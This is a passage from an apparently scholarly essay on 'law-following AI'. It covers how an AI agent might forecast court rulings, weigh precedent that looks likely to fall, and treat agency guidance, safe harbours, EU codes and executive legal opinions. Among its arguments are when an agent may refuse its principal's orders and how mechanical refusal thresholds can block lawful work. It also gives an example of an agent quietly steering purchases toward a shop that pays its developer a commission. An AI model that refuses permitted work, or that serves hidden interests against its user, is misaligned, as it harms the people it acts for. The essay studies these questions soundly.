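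*Law-Following AI* allows an agent to run some legal risk, because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply and because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. It gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable. A sensible threshold would also depend on how much harm a violation would do, and any threshold is only as reliable as the agent's probability estimates.

### What the agent may not count on

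The bad man's forecast includes the chance that he won't be caught. Suppose a factory owner asks her agent to have used solvent dumped in a river at night. There is, say, a 99% chance that a court that knew the facts would hold this unlawful, but only a 2% chance that anyone will find out. The bad man multiplies the two numbers, gets about 2%, and goes ahead. A law-following AI that refuses only when its forecast exceeds 5% would also go ahead if it forecast the chance of being caught and held liable, rather than the chance that a court that knew the facts would hold the act unlawful.

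A law-following AI has to estimate the probability that a court would hold an act unlawful if the case came before it and the court knew the facts. The AI therefore leaves out the chance of detection and the chance that the victim cannot afford a lawyer. *Law-Following AI* also bars an agent from reasoning that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, illegally hide evidence, commit perjury, or persuade the president to grant it a pardon. Any of these could change the result of a case, but none of them affects whether the conduct was legal. The ban on counting on pardons matters most for agents that work for the government, since O'Keefe and colleagues list possible pardons among the reasons criminal law restrains officials only weakly.

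Other influences on judges are harder to classify. In Five Minute Law's *Can AI Meet the Legal Realist Challenge?*, the Texas trial lawyer Zach Wolfe distinguishes "paper rules", which courts give as their reasons, from "real rules", which explain how cases come out. For example, an employer seeking a temporary injunction against a former employee who broke a promise not to compete must in theory show irreparable injury. Texas cases conflict on whether the broken promise is enough, and judges tend to cite the ones they like. Wolfe's real rule is that the trial judge does what seems fair and that an appeal will probably fail. He adds that a judge may misunderstand the law, be in a hurry, or favour a lawyer who donated to the judge's campaign.

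A client would pay to know about these influences, but an agent deciding whether an act is lawful should ignore at least some of them, because a judge who favours donors does not make the donors' conduct legal. Each time the agent excludes an influence, however, it predicts the decisions of a more idealised court. If it excludes them all, it is predicting a judge who always applies the law correctly, which is the same task as working out the law for itself.

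The agent could base its forecast only on factors that a court could openly give as reasons in its opinion. These include precedents, statutory wording, the court's usual methods of interpretation and the practical consequences it tends to care about, but not bribes, donations or a judge's bad mood. This restriction makes the forecast a worse guide to what will happen to the principal, so the agent may have to tell her both that a court ought to find her plan unlawful and that the local judge probably won't. Only the first conclusion should determine whether the agent carries out the plan.

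### How federal judges guess state law

American judges already make restricted predictions of this kind. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal court that hears an ordinary dispute between citizens of different states has had to apply state law. If the state's highest court has not settled the point, the federal judge predicts what it would say, which lawyers call an Erie guess. *An Erie Silence* (Shaull 2019) describes a federal court that had to decide whether the Minnesota Supreme Court would let people sue someone for carelessly choosing an independent contractor. The Minnesota court had never expressly allowed such suits. *Law-Following AI* offers Erie guesses as a model because everyone understands that some grounds for them are off limits, so a federal judge could not, for example, justify one by writing that the swing vote on the state court is easy to bribe.

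Clerkin (2021), in *Predicated Predictions*, studied the boldest of these guesses, in which a federal judge predicts that a state's highest court would abandon its own precedent. He found 97 of them between the 1940s and the 2010s and sorted the judges' arguments into groups. Some arguments are direct criticisms of the precedent, such as that it is outdated, bad policy or the product of a close vote. Others are based on later signs from the state's own courts, such as critical remarks in an opinion or courts no longer citing the case. The rest rely on outside developments, such as a new statute or a change in other states. The most common argument, used in 39 of the 97 cases, was that the law had changed almost everywhere else. In a few cases, the federal judge used individual state justices' past opinions to predict a majority for abandoning the precedent.

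State courts later agreed with 46 of the guesses and disagreed with 21, and the other 30 remain untested. Guesses that relied on the great age of the precedent did best, with 57% confirmed. Of those that relied on a change elsewhere, 49% were confirmed, falling to 45% when the judge added her own policy argument. The samples are small, and Clerkin warns that a single new case could move the figures noticeably. Still, the figures don't support treating one's own idea of good policy as evidence of what another court will do.

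Some wrong predictions stood for years. In 2009 the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania predicted that the state would adopt a newer set of rules on defective products. It kept applying that prediction until 2014, when the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, which had passed up earlier chances to adopt the rules, explicitly declined to do so. In another case, a woman named DeWeerth lost her claim to a stolen painting because a federal court predicted that New York would require owners to search diligently for their property. New York's highest court later rejected that requirement, but the federal court refused to reopen her case, reasoning that final judgments should stand.

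An agent could update its forecast within hours of a new ruling, so it need not repeat Pennsylvania's five years. In other respects it is worse placed than a federal judge, who hears argument from both sides, publishes reasons that a higher court can review, and in many states can send the question to the state's highest court. A shopping agent usually hears only from its principal, and no court will answer its questions. Erie guessing shows that conscientious officials can forecast law within limits, but an agent forecasting alone lacks much of what keeps them careful.

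*Making State Law in Federal Court* argues that the instruction to predict has confused federal courts, and that they should instead use their own judgment when state law is unsettled. If that is right, the leading legal example of prediction is really an example of judges deciding for themselves what the law is.

### Acting on a precedent that looks likely to fall

The judges in Clerkin could depart from a state precedent because they were standing in for the state's highest court. The Supreme Court does not let lower courts depart from its own precedents this way. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson* (1989), investors sued their brokers for fraud despite having agreed to arbitrate disputes. A 1953 precedent allowed some of their claims to go to court anyway. The appeals court thought later decisions had made that precedent obsolete and sent the investors to arbitration. The Supreme Court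 agreed that the claims should go to arbitration and overruled the 1953 case, but it held that the appeals court should have followed the precedent and left the overruling to the justices.

The Court repeated this in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997). Twelve years earlier, it had barred New York from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. Five justices had since called for reconsidering that decision, but the trial judge refused to lift the ban. The Supreme Court overruled its earlier decision and held that the judge had been right to refuse. So a lower court acts wrongly if it stops following a precedent before it is overruled, even if the court correctly predicts the overruling. Most American states have similar rules for their own courts. *State Court Structure and Precedent* (Curtis 2023) identifies Kansas as the one state whose rule lets its intermediate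 appeals court overrule a state supreme court precedent that it expects the supreme court to abandon.

The best example of why it can be right to predict what courts will do is the litigation over compulsory flag salutes. In 1940 the Supreme Court held, with one justice dissenting, that public schools could expel Jehovah's Witness children who refused for religious reasons to salute the flag. Two years later, three justices who had joined the majority said they had been wrong. When West Virginia families brought a new challenge that year, the federal district court counted four sitting justices on record against the precedent and declined to follow it. The Supreme Court affirmed in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). *Predicting, Up and Down* (Avery 2022) uses the case as an example of "predicting up", which means forecasting what a later decision-maker will do, as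 opposed to "predicting down", such as forecasting whether a defendant will turn up for trial.

Suppose a West Virginia school had employed an AI agent in 1942 and told it to prepare the children's expulsions. Binding precedent allowed them. Four justices opposed the precedent, three did not, and the other two seats had changed hands since 1940, so one vote from either would make a majority against it. If each of those votes was a coin toss, the chance that the precedent would fall was 75%. An agent that followed only enacted law would have complied, while one that predicted the Supreme Court's decision would have refused. The Court soon overruled the precedent.

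*The Foreshadow Docket*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, sets out the arguments on each side. The legal scholar Nina Varsava compares judges to people writing a chain novel, who each write a chapter and should prepare for plot turns they can see coming. She also argues from fairness that, if the higher court is going to change the rule anyway, people whose cases come up this year should be treated the same as people whose cases come up next year. As a counterpoint, the essay cites separate work by Richard Fallon, who argues that judges at different levels have different powers. A Supreme Court justice who thinks a precedent is mistaken may vote to overrule it, but a lower-court judge must apply it regardless. Lawrence Solum argues that predictions about the Supreme Court "are not law" and that judges should not decide cases based on them.

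An agent has no more power to set aside a precedent than an appeals court does, and probably less. If a binding precedent forbids an act, an agent that does it anyway, expecting the precedent to be overturned, breaks the law in force, however good its forecast. In the school's case, the precedent allowed the expulsions, so the agent could refuse without breaking any rule of constitutional law, although it would be disobeying its principal. Expected changes in precedent can therefore justify extra caution but should never justify ignoring a prohibition. The case for extra caution is strongest when, as in 1942, a government is about to do something to a person that courts will probably soon rule a violation of her rights.

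Signals from the Supreme Court have become more frequent and harder to read. The Court often issues emergency orders, which pause or restore a lower court's ruling while a case continues, and these orders sometimes hint at a change in the law. In February 2022, for example, it blocked a lower court's order that Alabama redraw its congressional districts. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the majority was acting on an "unexplained view that the law needs to change". The Court's full decision, in June 2023, upheld the order it had blocked. An agent that treated the emergency order as a preview of that decision would have been wrong about the law for sixteen months. Other signals are never tested because the case ends before a full decision.

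*The Foreshadow Docket* points out that courts grant emergency relief on standards such as a "fair prospect" of success, which can be well below 50%, so these orders cannot answer a question that demands high confidence. If a fair prospect means something like 30%, the order gives an agent no reason to think that a precedent is nearly certain to fall. But an agent that refuses any act with more than a 5% chance of being unlawful would have to stop as soon as it saw such an order. If it applied that threshold mechanically, it would stop doing things that binding precedent allows whenever the justices hinted at a change. A developer who wants to avoid this needs a higher threshold for expected changes in settled law than for questions that no court has answered.

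The Supreme Court has since given these orders somewhat more weight. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), it wrote that they do not settle the merits of a case but should inform how lower courts use their discretion in similar cases. That instruction concerns temporary relief, and it does not turn a hint about a future ruling into a precedent.

### Rules that never reach a court

There is little basis for predicting a court's decision when no court will ever decide the question. *Law-Following AI* treats this as perhaps the most important practical limitation of the predictive approach, and quotes the legal scholar Trevor Morrison on rules that bind the executive branch but are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form". A case is justiciable if a court has the power to decide it. Federal courts generally require a plaintiff who has personally suffered a concrete injury, and they leave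 some questions about war and foreign affairs to Congress and the president. Secrecy keeps other disputes out of court, since people rarely sue over things they do not know about.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, requires a president to end military action after 60 days unless Congress authorizes it, with a short extension for withdrawal. In 1999 the United States took part in a 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia. Members of Congress sued President Clinton, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2000 because the members lacked standing, and it did not decide whether he had broken the law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, later argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it.

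Suppose an AI agent has orders to plan the strikes for day 70. Holmes's bad man would see no duty, because no court will do anything to him. A law-following AI should ask what a court would hold if it did hear the case, but there are almost no decisions on which to base a prediction. The AI would have to interpret the statute on its own, and its conclusion would be a prediction about a court in name only.

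An executive-branch agent could instead predict what the Office of Legal Counsel would say. That office is a human authority with a body of published opinions, and the executive branch treats its interpretations as binding. But it works for the president, who is the agent's ultimate principal and the person the rule is supposed to restrain. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require an executive agent to refuse an interpretation that the president had adopted. Prediction therefore fails in government, where the article's case for law-following AI is strongest. An agent there needs a method for judging for itself what the law requires, and its developer still has to choose that method even after telling the agent to follow the courts.

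### Hart's and Dorf's objections

Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that prediction theories leave out obligation. If "he has a duty to do it" meant "he will probably suffer if he does not", it would be a contradiction to say that a man had a duty but would certainly escape punishment because he had fled the country or bribed the court. But nobody finds this contradictory. People who accept a rule treat a breach of it as a reason for punishment, not only as a sign that punishment will follow.

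Predicting how an honest and fully informed court would rule avoids the problems in Hart's examples, but it means accepting his main point. The agent has to ignore bribes because they have no bearing on whether conduct is legal, and to exclude them for that reason it must already have some idea of legality that does not consist in predictions. *Law-Following AI* also quotes the legal scholar Albert Alschuler's warning that people who adopt the bad man's outlook come to assume that a law they can easily evade is not law. An agent trained only on the consequences of court rulings might come to make the same assumption.

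Hart's other objection is that judges cannot decide cases by predicting their own rulings. A judge who must decide whether a child's toy car is a vehicle could predict either answer and make it correct by ruling that way. Hart compared this to a game with an official scorer. Players and spectators can usefully predict what the scorer will do, but the scorer needs the scoring rule. D'Amato (2009), in *Legal Realism Explains Nothing*, is more hopeful, and suggests that a deeper understanding of law as prediction might help reduce judicial lawmaking.

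A shopping agent is a player in Hart's game, so his objection does not apply to it. But *Law-Following AI* expects that governments may use agents to decide who is eligible for benefits, and such an agent is much more like the scorer. It could predict how a court would rule on appeal, but most people who lose a claim never appeal, so for them the prediction would be the final decision. They are owed a decision that applies the eligibility rules and gives reasons they can dispute. If many agencies used the same model, courts might also come to treat its decisions as the practice to look to, which would help make its predictions come true.

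In *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995), Michael Dorf objects to predictions based on the views of particular judges. As Clerkin summarises the objection, such predictions undermine the impersonality of law and encourage people to see it as the personal preferences of whoever is on the bench. In one of Clerkin's cases, a federal judge in Iowa predicted in 1976 that the state supreme court would not apply a certain statute, because a majority of its justices had already criticised it. A federal appeals court disagreed and applied the statute, but four years later the Iowa court struck it down as unconstitutional. Counting the justices' views was therefore a fairly good guide, but Dorf's objection would apply even if the method were perfectly accurate. An agent that used it might allow a landlord's plan on Monday and refuse it on Friday because a judge had retired in between, and no statute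 or ruling would explain the change.

Restricting the evidence used for prediction would partly meet Dorf's worry. The Volokh Conspiracy's *(When) Should Lower Courts Try to Predict Supreme Court Rulings?* separates several practices that lawyers group together as prediction, and is more open to following the general drift of a court's decisions than to applying precedents differently because the court's membership has changed. A tenant can read about the drift of decisions and argue over it. The district court in the flag-salute case did count votes, but it relied on opinions that the justices had published in their official capacity rather than on guesses about a new justice's politics.

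Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, imagines a program called Hercules that predicts legal outcomes better than any lawyer. A car company could use it to find out whether it would be liable if its self-driving cars sacrificed their passengers to save pedestrians. Davis accepts that this prediction requires no moral judgment. But someone who consults the law because she thinks she *ought* to follow it wants to know which of several interpretations to adopt, and Davis argues that she cannot decide this without making moral judgments. A law-following AI is supposed to be more like her than like the car company, so if Davis is right, a list of probabilities would not give it everything it needs.

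The best reply to Hart, who was criticizing a definition of law, is in a footnote to *Law-Following AI*. Even if the prediction theory is wrong about what law is, people may still be justified in using predictions to decide how to act when the law is uncertain. A patient can rely on what she expects a specialist to say about a rash without believing that the specialist's opinion determines what the rash is. Similarly, an agent can believe that statutes and precedents create real duties, and treat a court's likely ruling as good evidence of what those duties are. This also explains why the agent may not count on bribery, since a bought ruling is no evidence of what the law requires.

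Treating the forecast as evidence is risky because evidence can be outweighed. An agent that is very sure of its own reading might decide that the court is going to make a mistake, and act on the eccentric theory of the tax code after all. To prevent this, a court's likely ruling has to count for more than an expert opinion would. The Volokh Conspiracy post suggests an arrangement for judges that would largely achieve this. A lower-court judge has a duty to get the law right, and also a duty not to waste people's time and money on decisions that a higher court will reverse. Prediction then limits her own judgment without replacing it, and where the forecast is unclear she goes back to the underlying legal principles.

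Under this approach, an agent would work out its own reading of the statute, then drop it if the courts would probably reject it. This works well for eccentric readings, which courts predictably reject. It helps much less with a question like the kettle in April, where the forecast was close to even and either reading would have passed.

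## The case for following regulators' guidance, codes and other soft law

When an agent's forecast of how the courts would rule is close to even, it can turn to what the officials who enforce the statute have published. In the kettle case, an agent in April 2026 could have consulted the Justice Department's 2022 policy on when its prosecutors should bring charges under the anti-hacking statute. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a prosecution. But prosecutors treat access as unauthorized after a computer's owner has expressly revoked someone's permission, for instance in a written demand that the person received and understood. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay away, so an agent that followed the policy would probably have refused to log in.

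The policy was more specific than the statute, but it did not address the question that decided the appeal, whether the software or the customer had accessed Amazon's computers. It was also irrelevant to Amazon's own lawsuit, because it only guides prosecutors' charging decisions and does not cover when private companies may sue.

### What guidance has that a statute lacks

Guidance here means general, non-binding statements in which an agency tells the public how it interprets the law or plans to use its discretion. An agency can publish guidance in weeks, so it can address technology that is newer than the statute. Congress passed the core of the anti-hacking statute in 1986, long before shopping agents existed. Guidance also tends to use examples, and an agent can compare its own case with an example more easily than with a word like "authorization". He et al. found that models disagreed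 much less about a rule after it was reworded more precisely. Guidance can similarly clarify a vague statute without the legislature having to amend it.

The people who write guidance usually know the field, and a legislature has given them the job of applying the law in it. Following their guidance therefore partly answers the complaint that AI companies are choosing everyone's values. An agent that relies on the Food and Drug Administration about what a drug label must disclose is relying on officials whom Congress put in charge of drug labels.

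Guidance also gives companies notice of what an agency wants. In *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), Parrillo told a House committee that an agency without guidance may decide matters case by case, so a company may not learn what the agency wants until it has spent its money or faced an enforcement action. A lawyer for appliance manufacturers told him that without guidance they would be "cast adrift". A former official of the Securities and Exchange Commission recalled spending 30 hours a week answering questions by telephone, which produced inconsistent answers and favoured the companies that called. An AI agent that works from published guidance can give two customers the same answer to the same question, and either customer can look the guidance up.

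AI agents might also make better use of guidance than most people do. Parrillo cites estimates that an agency's guidance can run to twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations, and nobody keeps a complete collection. Large companies pay lawyers to read the parts that matter, and an AI agent could read them for a florist who doesn't have lawyers to do so.

### How much legal force it has in the United States

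An American agency normally makes a rule with the force of law by publishing a proposal, taking public comments, and responding to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 does not require this process for interpretive rules, which explain how an agency reads a statute or regulation, or for general statements of policy, which explain how it plans to use its discretion.

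In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that agencies can issue interpretive rules without taking public comments, but that in return those rules lack the force of law. The Labor Department had written in 1999 and 2001 that the overtime statute covered mortgage-loan officers. In 2006, after revising its regulations, it wrote that they were exempt. In 2010 it withdrew the 2006 letter and returned to its earlier view. It took no public comments on any of these interpretations. The bankers' association argued that an agency should have to take comments before reversing a settled interpretation. The Court disagreed, because Congress had exempted interpretive rules from that procedure whether they were new or revised.

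A judge may still find guidance convincing. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant claimed overtime for nights they had spent on call in the company's fire hall. The official who administered the overtime statute had published a bulletin on waiting time. The Supreme Court held that the bulletin did not control the case, but that judges could properly consult it. The weight such a document deserves depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. The Court said these factors give a document "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

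Some agency interpretations had more force than that between 1984 and 2024, when the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, though they may consult the agency's view. The Court noted that judges had traditionally given special respect to interpretations that an agency adopted around the time the statute passed and had kept since. It also thought an agency's view could be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. If a statute expressly gives an agency discretion, courts enforce the limits of that discretion and leave choices within those limits to the agency.

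*Loper Bright* changed less for guidance than for regulations, because the Supreme Court had already held in *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000) that opinion letters, agency manuals and enforcement guidelines did not qualify for *Chevron* deference. Courts have deferred more when an agency interprets its own regulations. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Administrative Law Leading Case* recounts that three separate opinions in *Perez* raised the worry that an agency could write a vague regulation and later interpret it however it liked. The Court narrowed that deference in 2019 but kept it. An agent predicting how a court will rule should therefore give somewhat more weight to guidance on a regulation than to guidance on a statute.

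These tests are hard for guidance about AI to meet. A 2025 document that applies a 1986 statute to shopping agents was not written in the statute's early years and cannot have a long record of consistency, so its persuasiveness has to come from sound reasoning and an accurate understanding of the technology.

### Why companies obey documents that do not bind them

Companies follow a surprising amount of guidance, given how little legal force it has. The main evidence on why comes from Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). Between September 2016 and July 2017 he interviewed 135 people, most for 60 to 90 minutes, without a fixed list of questions. Of these, 48% worked in industry, 26% in agencies, and 19% in unions and non-governmental organisations. He started with contacts of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that had commissioned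 the research, and asked the people he met for further names. The interviews covered eight fields of regulation, and about half the interviewees were experts on either the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency.

Parrillo found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, and he traced it to four features of regulation. Some companies need an agency's approval before they can sell a product or receive a benefit, so they do whatever seems likely to please it. Others deal with an agency so often that they are bound to break some rule eventually, and they want its goodwill when that happens. Many companies now employ compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reasons to stay on good terms with regulators. Finally, companies may fear an enforcement case, which can be ruinously expensive even if they win.

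The pressure is weak where these features are weak. Parrillo's examples are consumer protection by the Federal Trade Commission and workplace safety at most employers. He also found little sign that officials set out to coerce anyone, since the pressure comes mostly from how Congress designed each scheme.

The study is good evidence of how the pressure works, but it cannot show how common that pressure is. Parrillo sought out people who knew a lot about guidance, and 58 of the 100 interviewees from outside the agencies had once worked in one. Other regulated people, such as the owner of a small building firm, may never have read a guidance document.

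Holmes's bad man would follow guidance for most of these reasons too. A drug company obeys FDA guidance because it needs the agency's approval, even if the agency has misread the statute. A law-following AI cannot treat that pressure as evidence of what the law requires, just as it cannot treat a low chance of detection as evidence that dumping solvent is legal.

The pressure does affect what a loyal agent should do, however. A drug company would almost certainly want its agent to follow FDA guidance, so the agent should do so unless the company tells it otherwise. A builder who rarely sees a safety inspector may want something different. Her agent should tell her about the guidance, and it can go ahead with her plan if the law in force clearly allows it.

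### Safe harbours

Legislatures sometimes give people a legal reason to follow a non-binding document by creating a safe harbour, which protects someone from liability if she has followed a named standard or interpretation. In *Perez*, the Supreme Court mentioned a federal statute that gives employers a defence if they relied in good faith on the Labor Department's written interpretation of the overtime rules, even if the department later withdraws it. A bank whose payroll agent followed the 2006 letter until 2010 could have used this defence against a claim for overtime from those years.

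Some state AI laws now contain similar provisions. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans, among other things, building an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a comparable defence, but legislators postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect.

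California's 2025 statute on frontier AI developers goes further on the reporting of critical safety incidents. A state office may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the document then counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, but it violates the state act if it fails to meet the document's standards. The statute thus makes the guidance binding on developers that opt in, so even an agent that follows only enacted law would have to obey it.

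Most safe harbours do less. The overtime defence, for example, protects the bank from having to pay, but it does not establish that the 2006 letter's interpretation of the law was correct. An agent that considers only whether an act is lawful might refuse to rely on the letter. That seems too strict, because Congress decided that employers should be able to trust such letters. But the protection extends only as far as the statute that grants it, and an agent should not assume that other guidance comes with a similar defence.

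### The European code and guidelines

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one of two prominent soft-law documents under the European Union's AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all companies that provide general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few that make the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

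Companies that sign the code get easier treatment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the code, and a company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties the chapter covers. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Following the code does not, however, create a legal presumption that a company has met the Act's requirements, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, formal European standards can create that presumption. The code therefore makes compliance easier to demonstrate but is weaker than a full safe harbour.

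On 4 February 2025, two days after the Act's outright bans took effect, the Commission issued guidelines interpreting them, including the bans on harmful manipulation and social scoring. *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* calls the guidelines non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Even so, Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) expects them to persuade regulators and courts, which makes them similar to the bulletin in *Skidmore*. A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

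The guidelines are more useful than the code to an agent carrying out a task. If a retailer asks its agent to write sales messages aimed at people in financial distress, the guidelines can help the agent judge whether this would be illegal manipulation. The code mostly concerns how a company builds and documents its models. For example, signatories promise that when they crawl the web for training data, they will respect the files website owners use to exclude crawlers. An agent that collects training data for a signatory should keep that promise because its principal made it. That reason doesn't apply to a customer's shopping agent, even if it runs on the signatory's model.

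### Promises and borrowed duties

Companies also make voluntary commitments to governments. For example, several AI companies might promise to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They might also promise to meet minimum standards for internal controls, even though officials have not yet written those standards.

Commitments like these concern how companies organise themselves, so they give an agent almost no instructions for its own work. An agent told to follow the standards before officials had written them would have to guess their contents. Such a promise can still have legal consequences. A company that advertises an outside audit it never commissioned may break consumer laws against deception, and an agent should refuse to write that advertisement. Those laws would give it the same reason to refuse even if the company had never promised an audit.

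*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) suggests a different use for soft law. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Desai and Riedl think this leaves out conflicts of interest. In their example, a customer tells her agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent pays $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. It may have preferred the first shop because that shop opposes animal cruelty, or because the agent's developer earns a commission there. The customer stays within her budget but misses the best deal, and she may never find out.

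Desai and Riedl would therefore also train agents to be loyal and to disclose whether they are acting for their users. Both ideas come from the law of agency, which binds human agents. Desai and Riedl want developers to apply it to software by analogy, as soft law, because they fear that treating software as a legal agent would help companies escape responsibility. *Law-Following AI*, by contrast, would place legal duties on the agent itself. A related paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), adds that courts are likely to look more kindly on companies that take such steps early, and that these steps may reduce calls for regulation. These may be good reasons for companies to act, but fewer calls for regulation would not necessarily benefit the public.

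The proposal is attractive because a loyal agent rarely has to refuse its principal's requests. The woman buying a phonograph loses nothing if her agent must look for the best price. An industry code that required agents to refuse lawful purchases would need a much stronger justification.

### Opinions that bind officials

Some legal interpretations, such as the opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel, bind people only inside the government. The office gets this power from the president, who usually delegates it through the attorney general. President Trump restated the power in a February 2025 executive order, under which the legal opinions of the president and attorney general bind all executive-branch employees in their official work.

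An opinion of this kind can be badly wrong. In August 2002, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that physical pain counted as torture under the federal statute only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The Justice Department withdrew that opinion in 2004, though Congress had not changed the definition. A government AI agent that treated the office's opinions as law would have obeyed an order in 2003 to plan an interrogation that the opinion allowed.

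There are serious arguments for making a government AI agent accept such opinions. The executive branch needs a common view of the law, and an official who disagrees can object or resign but may not run her department on her own interpretation. An AI agent's refusal could also have more effect than any one official's. If a single model handled most of an agency's work, its refusal could stop a whole programme that the president and his lawyers believed to be lawful.

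But an agent that accepted every legal opinion would do little to restrain a president whose lawyers wrote what he wanted. Opinions also weaken the restraints on human officials. In 2005 Congress gave interrogators a defence if they did not know their methods were unlawful and a reasonable person would not have known either, and it made good-faith reliance on legal advice an important factor.

An agent could follow the executive branch's opinion where the law is unclear, and refuse where the opinion contradicts a binding court decision or the plain words of a statute. Soldiers follow a similar rule. They must obey orders in doubtful cases but refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful. If the agent refused, a human official could still carry out the plan and take personal responsibility for it. This rule would also intrude less on the president's authority than one that let an agent prefer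 its own reading in close cases.

### Procedure, withdrawal and authorship

The main objection to following guidance is that it lets agencies avoid the procedure for making binding rules. Congress exempted guidance from public comment on the understanding that it would not bind anyone. If most companies used AI agents that obeyed all agency guidance, an agency could get the effect of a regulation without publishing a proposal or answering comments.

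Human officials sometimes apply guidance rigidly. Parrillo found that agencies hesitate to make exceptions because competitors complain, critics suspect favouritism, and each exception brings more requests. He recommends "principled flexibility", in which an agency explains every departure in writing and then allows the same departure in similar cases. This takes staff time that many agencies lack. An AI agent could help its principal ask for an exception, but it should not treat the guidance as binding. FDA guidance, for instance, routinely states that companies may use another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations, so an AI agent that refused every alternative would be stricter than the FDA.

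Requiring more procedure would have drawbacks too. A drug company executive told Parrillo that he preferred to know the FDA's thinking "rather than wait twenty years" for a regulation. If agencies had to take comments on all guidance, they might publish less of it and go back to deciding case by case.

Guidance can also disappear after an election. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, published guidance explaining how that ban applies to software that screens job applicants. The agency took it off its website in January 2025, soon after a new president took office. A recruiting agent that treated guidance as law would have changed how it screened applicants that month, even though its principal's duties under the statute had not changed. In *Senate Hearing 114-517*, one speaker complained that an agency can change guidance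 on a whim as an administration's preferences change.

The case for deferring to soft law is much stronger for an agency's interpretation of its own statute than for commitments negotiated with the companies that make the agent, because those companies help shape the commitments that govern them. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how independent experts drafted the European code with contributions from many interested groups. That process is more open than one in which companies write a code alone, but the companies the code governs still took part. Regulated companies lobby legislators as well, though a legislature still has to vote on the result.

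### Guidance as evidence of what the law means

The best reply to these objections is that an agent can learn from guidance without treating it as law. Like a judge applying *Skidmore*, it can weigh how carefully the agency considered the question, whether its reasons are good, and whether it has been consistent. A withdrawn document may still contain a sound argument about the statute, although the withdrawal is a reason to check that argument more carefully. This approach also makes it harder for agencies to avoid public comment, because a poorly reasoned memo would have little influence.

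Suppose that in April a federal agency had announced that shopping agents may log in with a customer's permission, whatever the website's owner wants. In the invented forecast used earlier for the kettle, the chance that a court would find the purchase unlawful was 41%. Suppose also that this agency's interpretations match the courts' final rulings 75% of the time, whichever way the courts rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

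*p* = (0.41 × 0.25) / (0.41 × 0.25 + 0.59 × 0.75) ≈ 0.19

The announcement cuts the estimated risk by more than half, but an agent with a 5% threshold still refuses. The agency's views would have to match the courts' rulings about 93% of the time to bring *p* down to 5%. If the agency had announced the opposite view, *p* would have risen to about 68%. So in a close case, guidance can make a cautious agent more confident in refusing, but it will seldom lead the agent to go ahead.

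A law-following AI has to ignore announcements about enforcement when it decides whether an act is legal. In 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors to give low priority to most marijuana businesses that complied with state law, and in 2018 it withdrew that advice. Selling marijuana was a federal crime throughout, so the 2013 memo was evidence only of who would face charges. Many documents combine enforcement plans with interpretation of the law, as the department's policy on hacking does, so the AI has to separate the two passage by passage.

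If guidance counts only as evidence, following it is no longer a separate rule for handling unclear law. An agent that relies on its own legal judgment can use guidance to improve its reading of the statute, and an agent that predicts how courts will rule can use it to improve its predictions. Much of the appeal of following regulators remains, because their expertise and examples are still useful, but the agent can no longer simply look up an answer and act on it.

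Industry codes can also be evidence of what the law requires when it uses a standard such as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice was therefore relevant to what care required, but it did not settle the question. A court could treat an AI safety code the same way, so an agent that has to judge what is reasonable should read it. But if a code asks shopping agents to announce themselves to every website, and no statute or duty of care bears on the point, the code is not evidence of any legal duty and the customer can decide whether her agent follows it.

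## The case for acting on pending and expected legislation

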